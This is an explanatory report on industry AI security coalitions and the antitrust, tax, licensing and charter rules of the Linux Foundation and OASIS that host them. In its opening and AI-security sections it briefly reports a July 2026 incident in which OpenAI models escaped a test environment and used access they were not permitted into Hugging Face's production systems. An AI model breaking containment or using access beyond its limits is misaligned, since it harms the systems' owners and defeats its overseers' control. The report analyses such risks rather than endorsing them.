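# AI security coalitions in open-source foundations: the rules they inherit and their fit for frontier AI risk

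## The hosts, the coalitions and the law they answer to

AI security coalitions are groups of companies, many of them direct competitors, that work together to protect AI systems from attack. Most of the prominent ones, including the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Open Secure AI Alliance, operate inside older nonprofits that developers and technology companies created for open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on) or for technical standards. The two most important hosts are the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and many other software projects, and OASIS Open, which publishes standards in fields such as cybersecurity and identity. A coalition adopts many of its host's rules, including those on what competitors may discuss with each other.

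The companies have a practical reason to cooperate, because a trick that works against one developer's AI agent (a program that lets a model take actions, such as running code) will often work against another's. In IT Brew's *Red Hat launches ‘asago’ open-source community*, Mike Toole, who directs security at Blumira, said that no single company could build "a template for everyone". Grace Trinidad, an analyst at the research firm IDC, linked the new groups of summer 2026 partly to an incident that July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models.

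Rivals who meet to compare such incidents run a legal risk. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched days after the break-in, has proposed a confidential exchange for incident findings. The evidence could include prompts, logs, configurations and the versions of models and safeguards, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Investigators need this evidence, but it might also show competitors what a rival is about to release. Antitrust lawyers call such facts competitively sensitive information, a category that includes prices, costs, unreleased product plans and anything else that could help rivals coordinate instead of compete.

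### What a host provides

An open-source foundation is a nonprofit that handles the parts of a software project that programmers rarely want to do. It owns the project's name and logo, holds the money, signs contracts, employs administrative staff and publishes the rules on who decides what. The programmers mostly work for member companies or independently. The Linux Foundation is one example, and SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation announces Agentic AI Foundation joined by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block* (2025) lists Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, among its projects.

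In a standards consortium, companies follow a set procedure to draft, review and approve a common specification so that their products work together. They agree beforehand how to treat any patents the specification involves. OASIS is one such consortium, and CoSAI belongs to Open Projects, the programme OASIS added for joint work under open-source licences.

Both kinds of organisation can act as a neutral host. A neutral host is a nonprofit that gives rival firms a legal home, rules and staff for joint work, and none of those firms owns it. A hosted coalition is a group that works under a neutral host's rules.

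A host mostly saves a firm time. It already has a bank account, a template for the charter (the founding document that fixes a project's purpose, bodies and licences), an antitrust policy, and licence terms that lawyers at most large technology companies have already read. Google's security chiefs Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent about a year pulling the coalition together. When OASIS Open (2024) announced it, CoSAI had a charter, a governing board with two co-chairs, and three planned workstreams. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 without a host, had much less in place. Darío Gil of IBM told Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that the members were still working out how to govern it and might end up with an external nonprofit.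 The alliance got its own nonprofits in 2025. The comparison is loose, since IBM and Meta may have been in no hurry, but it gives some idea of the work a host saves.

The other gain is trust. Nvidia sells chips to much of the AI industry and also publishes its own models, so a company that contributed tools to an Nvidia-run project would be building up a supplier's or competitor's property. Nvidia handed its alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, about five weeks after the launch. The transfer settles who owns the result, but members may still not share anything valuable. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that when journalists raised this with Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, he conceded that "market drivers" would always lead a company to ask whether sharing was in its interest. He cited the number of participants as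 evidence of commitment, but this is weak evidence because joining requires little of a company.

### Antitrust law in brief

American law on collusion starts from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply them only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not break it, but two companies that agree on the same delay may.

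Courts condemn some agreements *per se*, meaning without asking about their actual effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers fall into this group, and a fair price is no defense. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The defendants can respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, such as through a better product or a common format that lets more firms enter. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

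A coalition that writes a free guide to stopping prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read, runs little antitrust risk. If its members agree on what to charge customers per query, they have no defence. The hard cases lie between these, and they include some of the agreements that would matter most for very capable systems. For instance, developers might promise one another to hold back any model that lacks a certain safeguard. They may have only safety in mind, but a plaintiff would describe the promise as competitors agreeing to limit output, and that description would fit wherever they made it, including in a Linux Foundation meeting. A host's agendas, minutes and rules about forbidden topics make an unlawful agreement less likely and a lawful one easier to defend, but they do not give members immunity.

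The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition, and it expressly covers "decisions by associations of undertakings", which include a coalition's formal decisions. An agreement with an anticompetitive object is unlawful without proof of effects, which resembles the American *per se* rule. Unlike that rule, Article 101(3) in principle exempts any agreement that meets four conditions: it improves production, distribution or technical progress; consumers get a fair share of the benefit; the restrictions are indispensable; and substantial competition survives. Security work could plausibly meet these conditions, but the companies would have to prove it.

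### Tax status and licences

"Nonprofit" covers two very different kinds of organisation in American tax law. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity in the broad sense, with a charitable, educational or scientific purpose. It must serve the public and can do only limited lobbying, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(6) organisation, such as the Linux Foundation, is a trade association that exists to advance the common interests of a line of business. It can lobby much more freely, and companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the portion that pays for lobbying.

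Neither status changes a member's exposure under the Sherman Act. The two differ in whom the organisation exists to serve. A trade association can do a great deal of public good, as the Linux Foundation's software shows, but its legal purpose does not oblige it to put the public's interest ahead of its industry's when they diverge.

Hosts also set the terms on which anyone may use the joint work. A copyright licence is permission from the owner of a text or program to copy, change or distribute it. A patent licence is permission to make, use or sell a patented invention, which matters because a program that anyone may copy can still infringe a patent. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a program for any purpose, including purposes its programmers would dislike.

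### Five bodies

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are spread unevenly across the bodies below.

| Body | Home and starting date | Purpose | Latest membership count | Frontier developers taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | OASIS Open, July 2024 | Guidance and tools for building and running AI systems securely | More than 40 partners (February 2026) | Google, Meta and Microsoft as Premier Sponsors; Anthropic and OpenAI as founding sponsors |
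| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta, December 2023; its own two nonprofits since 2025 | Open models, shared evaluation methods, research funding | More than 50 at launch | Meta |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation, December 2025 | Open standards and software for AI agents | 305 (October 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia, July 2026; Linux Foundation since September 2026 | Open tools for cyber defence and for securing AI agents | More than 100 companies (October 2026) | Microsoft; not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI |
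| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Linux Foundation, 2020 | Security of open-source software in general | Three new members in November 2026 | Google and Microsoft as members; Anthropic and OpenAI as donors |

The AI Alliance is the exception, because the Linux Foundation is one of its founding members but does not house it. Its name is easily confused with that of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is a Linux Foundation project.

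CoSAI's count comes from the Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) announcement that Meta had joined as a Premier Sponsor, its top tier. The announcement's list of Premier Sponsors includes the accounting firm EY and the security companies Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, but not Intel, which was a founding Premier Sponsor in 2024. A founding sponsor may therefore not be a sponsor today, and this caveat applies to the table's entry for Anthropic and OpenAI.

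The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) is the largest and the fastest growing, with about 60 new organisations in one quarter. One was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, which joined as an Associate Member. Security is only part of what the foundation does. It mainly works to make agents from different companies work together, and its founding projects include the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data.

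The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. By 4 August it had over 120 organisations, according to the same magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In October the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, while Weatherford spoke of "hundreds and hundreds" more that the Linux Foundation was still vetting. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it had developed with Microsoft and alliance partners for finding and reducing risks in AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

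Which companies are missing from the coalition matters more than how many have joined. It is the coalition with a plan to pool reports of AI incidents, but as of October the company whose models broke into Hugging Face was not a member. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, said at the launch that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". Their absence does not necessarily mean they are hostile to the group, since Tech.eu cited earlier reports that OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to it. Weatherford gave no reason for OpenAI's absence when asked directly about the company.

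Giving a grant does not in itself make a company a member of OpenSSF. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and assigned OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega, to manage them.

### AI security and frontier AI risk

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they depend on, from attackers. At its launch, CoSAI listed threats including model theft, prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Frontier AI risk is the broader danger of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse, theft or the systems' own actions.

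The two overlap when a thief copies a powerful model, which breaches the developer's security and also lets the thief misuse the model. They don't overlap when nobody has attacked the AI system, such as when a paying customer asks a model for help with a biological weapon. The July incident was a different kind of problem for each company. Hugging Face had an intruder, which is an ordinary security problem even if the intruder was unusual. OpenAI had a model that went beyond its permitted limits, and better defenses against outsiders would not have prevented that.

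Organisations in the field have not settled this vocabulary. CoSAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and five other bodies formed a coordination group called MOSAIC in April 2026. Its first tasks include agreeing on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, according to GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). OpenSSF had joined by November, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*.

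The distinction affects what a host can do. Open-source foundations are practised at fixing security flaws: somebody repairs the code and the project publishes the repair. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue". Misuse raises a further difficulty, because testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous requires expert questions and correct answers. Some of those answers are hazardous information, meaning true information that would help someone cause serious harm if published. A project that puts its work in a public repository by default has nowhere obvious to keep those answers.

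## How the Linux Foundation sets up a project

A company that brings software to the Linux Foundation usually deals with two or three legal entities, although the public sees one name. One entity owns the project's name and sets the rules for its developers. Another holds the money that member companies pay. For the most part, this arrangement lets companies fund a project without buying control of its code. In the Agentic AI Foundation, however, the eight companies in the top membership tier also fill the committee that reviews new projects.

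### From proposal to launch

A new project can join the Linux Foundation on its own or as part of a group of projects that share a fund, such as the one run by the Agentic AI Foundation. To join that group, a developer fills in a form describing the software, its contributors and how it relates to the Agentic AI Foundation's existing technologies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its Technical Committee then checks the project's status and health, and an accepted project goes through onboarding to bring it into line with the Linux Foundation. The governing board can approve new projects. Most of the legal work happens during onboarding, when the owner hands over the trademark and the developers adapt the host's charter template.

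The foundation recently made entry easier. It used to require wide use in production and maintainers (the people who review and accept changes) from a range of employers. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, explained in *Catch Them Early* that new projects could not meet these requirements, so the board and the Technical Committee had added a "Sandbox" phase for early work. The drawback is that a project can now enter while one company still employs everyone who understands it, but shared governance is much easier to set up before a project has thousands of users.

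### The legal layers

The Linux Foundation is an Oregon nonprofit mutual benefit corporation, the state's category for nonprofits that serve their members. Its bylaws, adopted on 7 March 2024, let it do anything that tax law allows a 501(c)(6) trade association to do (Linux Foundation, 2024). Its stated purposes are to "support, promote, protect and standardize Linux and other open source software and technologies". Open tools for AI security fit these purposes easily, but a private channel between developers of closed models is harder to fit.

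Members have no ownership of the corporation or claim to its property, and joining does not in itself make them liable for its debts. If the corporation dissolved, the board would give any remaining assets to other organisations that further its purposes.

Many software projects are organized one level down, in LF Projects, LLC. This is a Delaware series LLC, a company divided into separate series that can each hold their own assets and liabilities. Each project is its own series, so the formal name of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC".

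A series can do most of what a company can. It can sign contracts, own property, and sue or be sued in its own name, as the law-book chapter *Series LLCs* explains. The Delaware statute, reproduced in Justia's *2022 Delaware Code* (2022), also provides for a "protected series". If the company keeps separate records for such a series and gives the required public notice, one project's creditors cannot collect from another project.

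Courts have rarely tested this protection, and *Series LLCs* cites commentators who argue that many questions remain open as a result. This uncertainty probably matters little for a software library that nobody is likely to sue. An exchange that held companies' confidential incident reports would carry much more legal risk, and its members would want more certainty about the protection.

LF Projects, LLC also owns the names of its projects. Justia's *LF Projects, LLC Trademarks* lists it as the owner of marks such as Acumos and Akraino, both for networking software. The Linux Foundation owns other marks directly, and under its trademark guidelines, projects with their own corporations have their own marks. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, personally owns the name "Linux".

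The Linux Foundation usually keeps a project's money separately, in a directed fund. It holds the fund for one purpose, and a board of the paying members decides how to spend it. The Linux Foundation's *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2018) sets out this arrangement for KernelCI, which tests the core of Linux. The fund is a "directed fund project of The Linux Foundation", while the software project it supports is a series of LF Projects, LLC. The fund has no company of its own, so the Linux Foundation has to sign its contracts and take responsibility for them.

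| | Linux Foundation | LF Projects, LLC | Directed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Oregon nonprofit corporation, 501(c)(6) | Delaware series LLC | Money inside the Linux Foundation |
| Trademarks | Its own marks | Names of its projects | None |
| Money | Its own dues and the directed funds | Each series can hold its own | Members' payments for one purpose |
| Contracts | Signs its own | Each series can sign its own | The Linux Foundation signs |
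| Liability | The corporation, not its members | Each series for its own debts | The Linux Foundation |

Other Linux Foundation bodies use simpler forms. Under Linux Foundation Europe's *General Rules of Operation Policy* (2022), a project is a sub-committee of that organisation and has no company of its own. A coalition concerned about liability should ask which branch of the foundation it would join.

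### The technical charter

The technical charter governs a project's developers and follows a template. The charter of L3AF, a networking project, has eight parts: mission and scope, the steering committee, voting, compliance with policies, community assets, general rules, intellectual property, and amendments.

The mission is typically a sentence or two on what the project builds. The scope covers the software itself and usually the documentation and testing that help people use it. Founders have a lot of freedom in writing both and should use it carefully. If a project's scope covers only security software, its developers would need to amend the charter before running something like an emergency hotline between AI companies.

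A Technical Steering Committee (TSC) directs the technical work. Under a signed charter on the wiki of LF Networking, the Linux Foundation's group of networking projects, the TSC's first voting members are all the founding participants who worked on the software before its public announcement. After a transition period of up to 24 months, the TSC itself decides its size and who may vote. If one company's engineers wrote the software, they can therefore hold every vote for up to two years and then write the rules for choosing their successors.

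Anyone who accepts the charter may contribute code or documents. Committers have permission to change the code directly. A majority of them can promote a contributor to committer, and removing a committer takes a majority of the others. The TSC may change these roles or create new ones if it documents them publicly.

A project's technical steering committee (TSC) approves sub-projects, sets the release process and appoints people to work with other standards groups. It also sets the policy for reporting security problems, so two Linux Foundation projects may handle a newly discovered flaw quite differently.

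The charter asks TSC members to seek consensus before voting, and each member has one vote. Half of the members make a quorum. A vote at a meeting needs a majority of those present, while an electronic vote needs a majority of the whole committee. On a TSC of ten, five people can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a decision, but the same decision by email would take six votes. If the committee cannot resolve a vote, any voting member may ask the Series Manager, who acts for the host, to help settle it.

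The compliance clause binds the project to the host's policies, including its antitrust policy. The community assets clause gives LF Projects, LLC the project's trademarks. Developers normally keep control of the code repositories, web domains and social media accounts. A group that leaves can copy the open-source code, but it needs the host's consent to take the project's name.

The general rules are short and mostly about conduct. In its version, Linux Foundation Europe asks projects to work professionally, protect the goodwill of the host and its partners, and respect other people's trademarks. An AI security group could follow these rules without difficulty, but they would not help it decide what to do with a dangerous finding.

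MCP's intellectual property rules are typical. Contributors keep their copyright and offer their work under a standard open-source licence, and the project passes it on under the same terms. The project's technical leaders can approve a different open licence as an exception.

Amending a standard technical charter usually takes a vote of two-thirds of the entire TSC, or seven members on a committee of ten, and LF Projects must then approve the change. This second approval makes it harder for a founding company with a large block of votes to rewrite the charter for its own benefit.

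### The funding charter

Companies that want to fund a project must already be members of the Linux Foundation. They sign a participation agreement with the funding charter attached. Under the agreement for the x402 Foundation, signing creates an "irrevocable, binding obligation" to make the payments.

The charter creates a governing board to raise, budget and spend the money. Under the Linux Foundation's *The LF Edge Foundation Charter* (2021), the fund pays for infrastructure and support across several projects in edge computing (running software close to where people use it). That charter leaves each project's governance to the project's own technical charter. A fund can also serve one project, as in the Linux Foundation's *The OpenSearch Software Foundation Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*.

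Under a standard clause, a project's board and the Linux Foundation jointly guide the fund, in keeping with the foundation's tax-exempt status. Law Insider, a contract database, lists the same wording in 18 agreements, so a new coalition should expect it too. If the board wanted to spend money on something a trade association may not do, it would have to defer to the foundation. The board also needs the foundation's approval to amend the funding charter.

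Linux Foundation Europe states the host's position more bluntly in its terms for a project it abbreviates as OWF, which give it "custody of and final authority over" the project's money. Under such terms, a coalition's board directs money that the host controls. Linux Foundation Europe also charges an administrative fee of 9% on the first €1 million of receipts each year and 6% on the rest, which would come to €210,000 on receipts of €3 million. The fee covers sponsorship records, finance, accounting and human resources, and may well be good value for a coalition without staff.

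### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) is an example of a directed fund. It started on 9 December 2025 with projects from three companies. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a plain text file that tells a coding agent how to work on a particular program. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, an agent-building framework that runs on the user's own machine. Later additions include Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, and two tools that route agents' traffic to models and other software.

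The governing board began with eight Platinum members, the foundation's top paid tier, each with a guaranteed seat: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2026 the board added Zhong Wu of Shopify to represent the Gold members, the next tier down. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects.

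The board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, wrote that the committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. Projects keep full control of their technical direction after they join, so the committee does not do the job of a project's TSC. The foundation also has seven working groups, including one on security and privacy. They are open to members of every tier and send proposals to the board and the committee.

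MCP's developers therefore decide on changes to MCP. For example, they have worked on how to let an agent connect to a server whose operators have never dealt with it. Older systems for granting access assume that a developer has registered an application in advance. Nalley warned that without registration, attackers can trick users into giving access to the wrong party. SEP-991, one proposed solution, has an application identify itself through a metadata document that the server can check.

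"SEP" stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal. Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol, a change like this goes through the following steps:

1. Someone submits the proposal in writing. A working group may already have developed it, and outsiders can comment.
2. The Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, discuss it and vote. They meet every two weeks and should publish their notes on proposals.
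3. The Lead Maintainers may veto the result. They have the final word, and the rules expect them to explain their reasoning in public.
4. If the proposal survives, the project publishes the changed specification under its open-source licence.

Neither the foundation's governing board nor the Technical Committee has a vote at any of these steps. LF Projects would have to approve a change to MCP's decision-making process, but not a change to the protocol itself.

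Unlike the TSC in the networking charter, where every member has an equal vote, MCP has two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can overrule everyone else and who appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Open-source developers call this arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life". It predates the transfer, and Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that it would remain unchanged. The Linux Foundation was evidently willing to accept a project that a few named people control, so long as no member company has a formal right to that control.

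### What the split prevents and what it leaves open

Separating control of money from control of code prevents the simplest abuse, in which a Platinum member uses its board seat to force a feature into MCP or keep a rival's feature out. MCP's rules also reserve no maintainer roles for companies. Maintainers serve as individuals and keep their roles when they change jobs.

A company's influence over its own staff is harder to remove. According to Nalley, Soria Parra and Core Maintainer Paul Carleton work for Anthropic, and Core Maintainer Nick Cooper works for OpenAI. They may well use independent judgment, but their employers pay their salaries and can usually decide how much time they spend on MCP. A company without a reserved seat can also gain influence by hiring people who already hold seats.

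The board has indirect influence too. It can pay for a security audit of one project and not another, or admit a project that competes with an existing one. In the Agentic AI Foundation, the top tier has particular influence over admissions, because the same eight companies fill the Technical Committee and all but one of the board seats that Nalley describes. Surtani, who also helps shape which projects join, was head of open source at Block and SiliconANGLE's source there when the foundation launched. A small firm with a competing technology has some reason to worry, though it is reasonable for companies that fund a foundation to want a say in what it takes on.

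Nalley cites MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show dashboards and forms inside a conversation, as evidence that neutral governance works. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, which he credits to MCP's move to the foundation. The move probably doesn't fully explain their cooperation, since MCP Apps launched only seven weeks after the foundation did and built on software that OpenAI and independent developers already had. The example shows that two rivals could work together under these rules, but they might have done so anyway.

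The split between the board and the maintainers could cause trouble in an emergency. If an audit funded by the board found a serious flaw in MCP, the board could offer money for a repair and urge the maintainers to act, but it could not order them to change the specification or withdraw a release. This is sensible for most software, because the maintainers understand the code better than the directors do. But a coalition that expects to handle urgent threats would need to decide in advance who can order a halt, and the standard charters do not give its funders that power.

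### Specifications and the Appia Foundation

Groups that mainly write specifications can instead use the Joint Development Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation's family that gives companies ready-made agreements for drafting a standard together. It also uses a series LLC, Joint Development Foundation Projects, LLC. As with LF Projects, each series can hold its own name and money, sign its own agreements and bear its own debts.

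The Appia Foundation took this route. It launched on 17 June 2026 with backers including Arm, Google, Mastercard, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens, according to BriefGlance's *Appia Foundation Launches to Forge a Standard for Verifiable AI Trust* (2026). It plans to write requirements for trustworthy AI systems and tests that show whether a system meets them. A model developer could assess its model once and pass the evidence to its customers. A company that built a customer service program on the model would then assess only its own additions.

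Appia's output is mostly text that other organisations will apply to their own products, so it has good reason to use a host that specialises in specifications. The division between the two routes isn't strict, though, since MCP is also a specification and is in LF Projects, LLC. The choice affects the patent terms that members accept, which matter more when many companies will each implement the same standard.

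The Joint Development Foundation's series LLC structure keeps any one member from owning the specification, but a company's power over the agenda depends on who may vote, who chairs the groups and who supplies the drafters. BriefGlance also reports that the structure ensures that "no single member can dominate the agenda", which is more than a legal form can guarantee.

### What a project can change

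A project writes its own mission and scope, and it can choose to be led by an elected committee, a benevolent dictator or something in between. It can also decide how contributors gain authority and how people should report security flaws. With the host's approval, it can adopt its own code of conduct.

A project has much less say over the host's policies. LF Projects requires everyone who takes part in its projects to follow its rules on antitrust, general operations, privacy, telemetry, terms of use and trademarks. The telemetry policy, which governs the collection of data from people who run the software, would matter for any security tool that automatically reports attacks to its developers.

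LF Projects can also change these policies without a project's consent, by posting the new text on its website. Most changes take effect after 30 days, but changes to the terms of use or the trademark policy take effect immediately. A project needs LF Projects' approval to amend its own charter.

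## How OASIS runs CoSAI as an Open Project

CoSAI cannot widen the scope in its charter, even if every sponsor votes in favour, because its host, OASIS Open, only lets projects clarify or narrow their scope. A Linux Foundation project can widen its mission, usually with the support of two-thirds of its technical committee and the consent of LF Projects. OASIS also gives the paying companies more say over publications. CoSAI's board must approve anything the coalition officially releases, whereas the Agentic AI Foundation's board has no vote on changes to MCP.

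### Filing a charter

Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), a project needs at least one sponsor and one named contributor to start, and the sponsors' combined dues must reach a minimum that the OASIS board of directors sets. A single company can found a project if its dues are high enough, but the project can't approve a specification until a second sponsor joins its board.

The founders write a charter on OASIS's template and send it to the Open Project Administrator, who runs the programme for OASIS. The charter must contain a statement of purpose, a scope of work, and the number of repositories the project wants (public online folders that record every change), with an open-source licence for each. The statement of purpose is not binding, but the scope limits which specifications the project may later approve.

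The Administrator checks that the name is free to use and replies in writing. In its handbook for founders, OASIS promises to launch a project within five business days of the final submission. Staff then build the project's site on GitHub, a service for hosting code, and invite people to take part. Before the submission, companies take longer to decide whether to join and what they want the charter to cover. This probably accounts for much of the year that Google spent organizing CoSAI.

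The handbook's advice on scope is risky because the Open Project Rules let founders narrow a project's scope but not expand it. OASIS encourages founders not to let the scope "constrain the work" and assures them that they can refine the text throughout the project's life. A founder who relied on this advice might write a narrow scope, expecting to expand it later.

CoSAI's charter describes the project's scope as "broad by design" and covers security risks specific to AI systems, such as model theft. It also lists several topics that CoSAI does not expect to cover, including the use of models to generate malware.

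### CoSAI's board, committee and workstreams

The Project Governing Board (PGB) has overall control. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member, and the Technical Steering Committee (TSC) sends one more. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, the PGB is responsible for strategy, the budget, partnerships and approving official work. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as the board's co-chairs.

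The Technical Steering Committee (TSC) advises the Project Governing Board (PGB) and oversees the technical work. CoSAI formed it in October 2024 under J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024). Its members include sponsors' representatives, and it has appointed seats for people from universities, nonprofits and governments.

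Most of the writing happens in workstreams, which the PGB defines. CoSAI has four:

- The supply chain workstream adapts existing methods for recording how software was built, so that a company can check who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since.
- The defenders workstream advises security teams on where to invest as AI models get better at cyberattacks.
- The risk governance workstream is developing a checklist and scorecard for companies to assess their AI products. Its proposed deliverables also include responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.
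- The agents workstream develops secure designs for AI agents.

The charter named only three workstreams and did not mention agents. CoSAI could add the fourth, on agents, because the scope covers building and operating AI systems securely, and an agent is an AI system. A broad scope can therefore cover a good deal of new technology without an amendment.

Maintainers run the repositories. They review changes, decide which version is the main one, and mark old material as superseded, but they may not delete contributions. They need not work for a sponsor. CoSAI says in one place that the PGB appoints them and in another that the TSC does. The *Committee Operations Process* (OASIS, 2022) allows either body to appoint them.

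These maintainers have much less independence than MCP's two Lead Maintainers. OASIS expects maintainers to carry out the technical consensus of the TSC, the contributors and the PGB. The PGB can remove a maintainer at any time for failing to do the job, after giving notice to the maintainer and the TSC.

### The powers the board must keep

The PGB can delegate much of its work to the TSC, but the Open Project Rules reserve these decisions for the board itself:

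- electing or removing its chairs;
- approving a release, which is an official publication of the project, or a group release, which bundles several together;
- approving a draft specification or a final one;
- nominating a specification as an OASIS Standard;
- submitting work to an outside standards body.

The TSC may recommend any of the approvals on this list. An engineer at a company that pays nothing can therefore write most of a CoSAI paper, but only the sponsors and the TSC's one representative vote on whether to publish it. This gives sponsors some protection from work they have paid for and disagree with. It also gives them a chance to resist publishing a draft that makes their products look bad. They would have to do so fairly openly, because OASIS requires projects to keep public records of their decisions.

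### Why the scope cannot grow

Under Section 5.6 of the Open Project Rules, even clarifying or narrowing the project's scope requires a Special Majority Vote. OASIS (2020) defines this as a vote in which at least two-thirds of all eligible voters vote yes and no more than a quarter vote no.

On a board of 12, eight votes in favour and three against would be enough, but a fourth vote against would block the change. Members who miss the ballot also make it harder to reach two-thirds, because the threshold is a share of all eligible voters, including those who don't vote. A PGB can reduce this problem by adopting OASIS's attendance rules, under which members who are repeatedly absent lose their vote until they start attending again.

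Other parts of the charter are easier to change. For example, the board can add a planned publication if more than half of its eligible voters agree, which would be seven votes on a board of 12. The new publication must fall within the existing scope. No amendment takes effect until the Open Project Administrator announces it.

The limit on scope protects companies that own patents. A company with a seat on the PGB promises not to enforce certain patents against people who implement the project's specifications, including parts that other companies wrote. The promise covers only specifications within the scope in effect when the board approved them, so the company's lawyers can read the scope before joining and estimate which patent rights it might give up.

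Because a vote cannot widen CoSAI's scope, a company with valuable patents on malware detection could join to work on model theft without worrying that the project will later cover that subject too. If a vote could widen the scope, the other sponsors could approve a specification for malware detection, and the company's competitors could then use its inventions for free. The company could avoid this by leaving the board in time, since it would get 14 days' notice before the vote on a draft and another seven days after approval to withdraw. But it would have to watch the notices closely and give up its seat.

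### Taking up a risk outside the charter

If CoSAI's sponsors wanted a specification for how developers should stop their models from writing malware, they would have trouble presenting the change as a clarification of the charter, because the charter lists malware generation as out of scope. Their clearest route would be to found a second Open Project with its own charter.

OASIS could launch the new project within a week of receiving the final charter, but the sponsors would first have to commit to paying the project's dues. Any company wanting a board seat would also have to sign a Contributor License Agreement (CLA) that names the new project and sets out the rights contributors grant in their work. This would give the company's lawyers another chance to compare its patents with the project's scope. The founders would need CoSAI's approval to include its name in the project's name.

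CoSAI could also leave the subject to another organisation. Its charter provides for joint work on particular topics with groups such as OpenSSF and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. This would not require a new charter, but CoSAI's sponsors would have less control over the result.

The scope limits papers less than it limits specifications. Under the Open Project Rules, it restricts only work on its way to becoming a standard, while any product made from material in the project's repositories can become a release. CoSAI's board could arguably publish general advice on malware generation without breaking OASIS's rules. But it could not add that paper to the charter's list of planned deliverables, and some sponsors might object that they had joined on the understanding that CoSAI would avoid the subject.

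This difference matters for frontier AI risk because CoSAI has some freedom to publish advice on dangers its founders did not plan for, but almost none to turn that advice into a specification backed by patent promises. An organisation that wants to write standards for risks nobody has identified yet should therefore be cautious about adopting this rule. A very broad scope would help, but patent owners might then refuse to join.

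### From a draft to an official release

CoSAI approved its own governance document in August 2024 and updated it in October 2025. The document adds steps below the PGB. A guide to limiting what an AI agent can do with a user's passwords can serve as an example of how they work.

Contributors would write the guide in the agents workstream's public repository. Anyone could comment on it, but anyone contributing more than minor corrections would have to sign the CLA first. Maintainers would accept or reject changes until the workstream agreed the draft was ready. After a five-day review, the TSC would vote on the guide. If a majority of the TSC approved it, the PGB would make the final decision through a consensus call.

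In a consensus call, the chairs ask whether members object to a proposal instead of asking each one to vote for it. Open-source projects often use a form of this called lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. This saves a lot of time when most members have no strong opinion about a technical paper. But silence counts as agreement, so approval does not show how many members read the paper.

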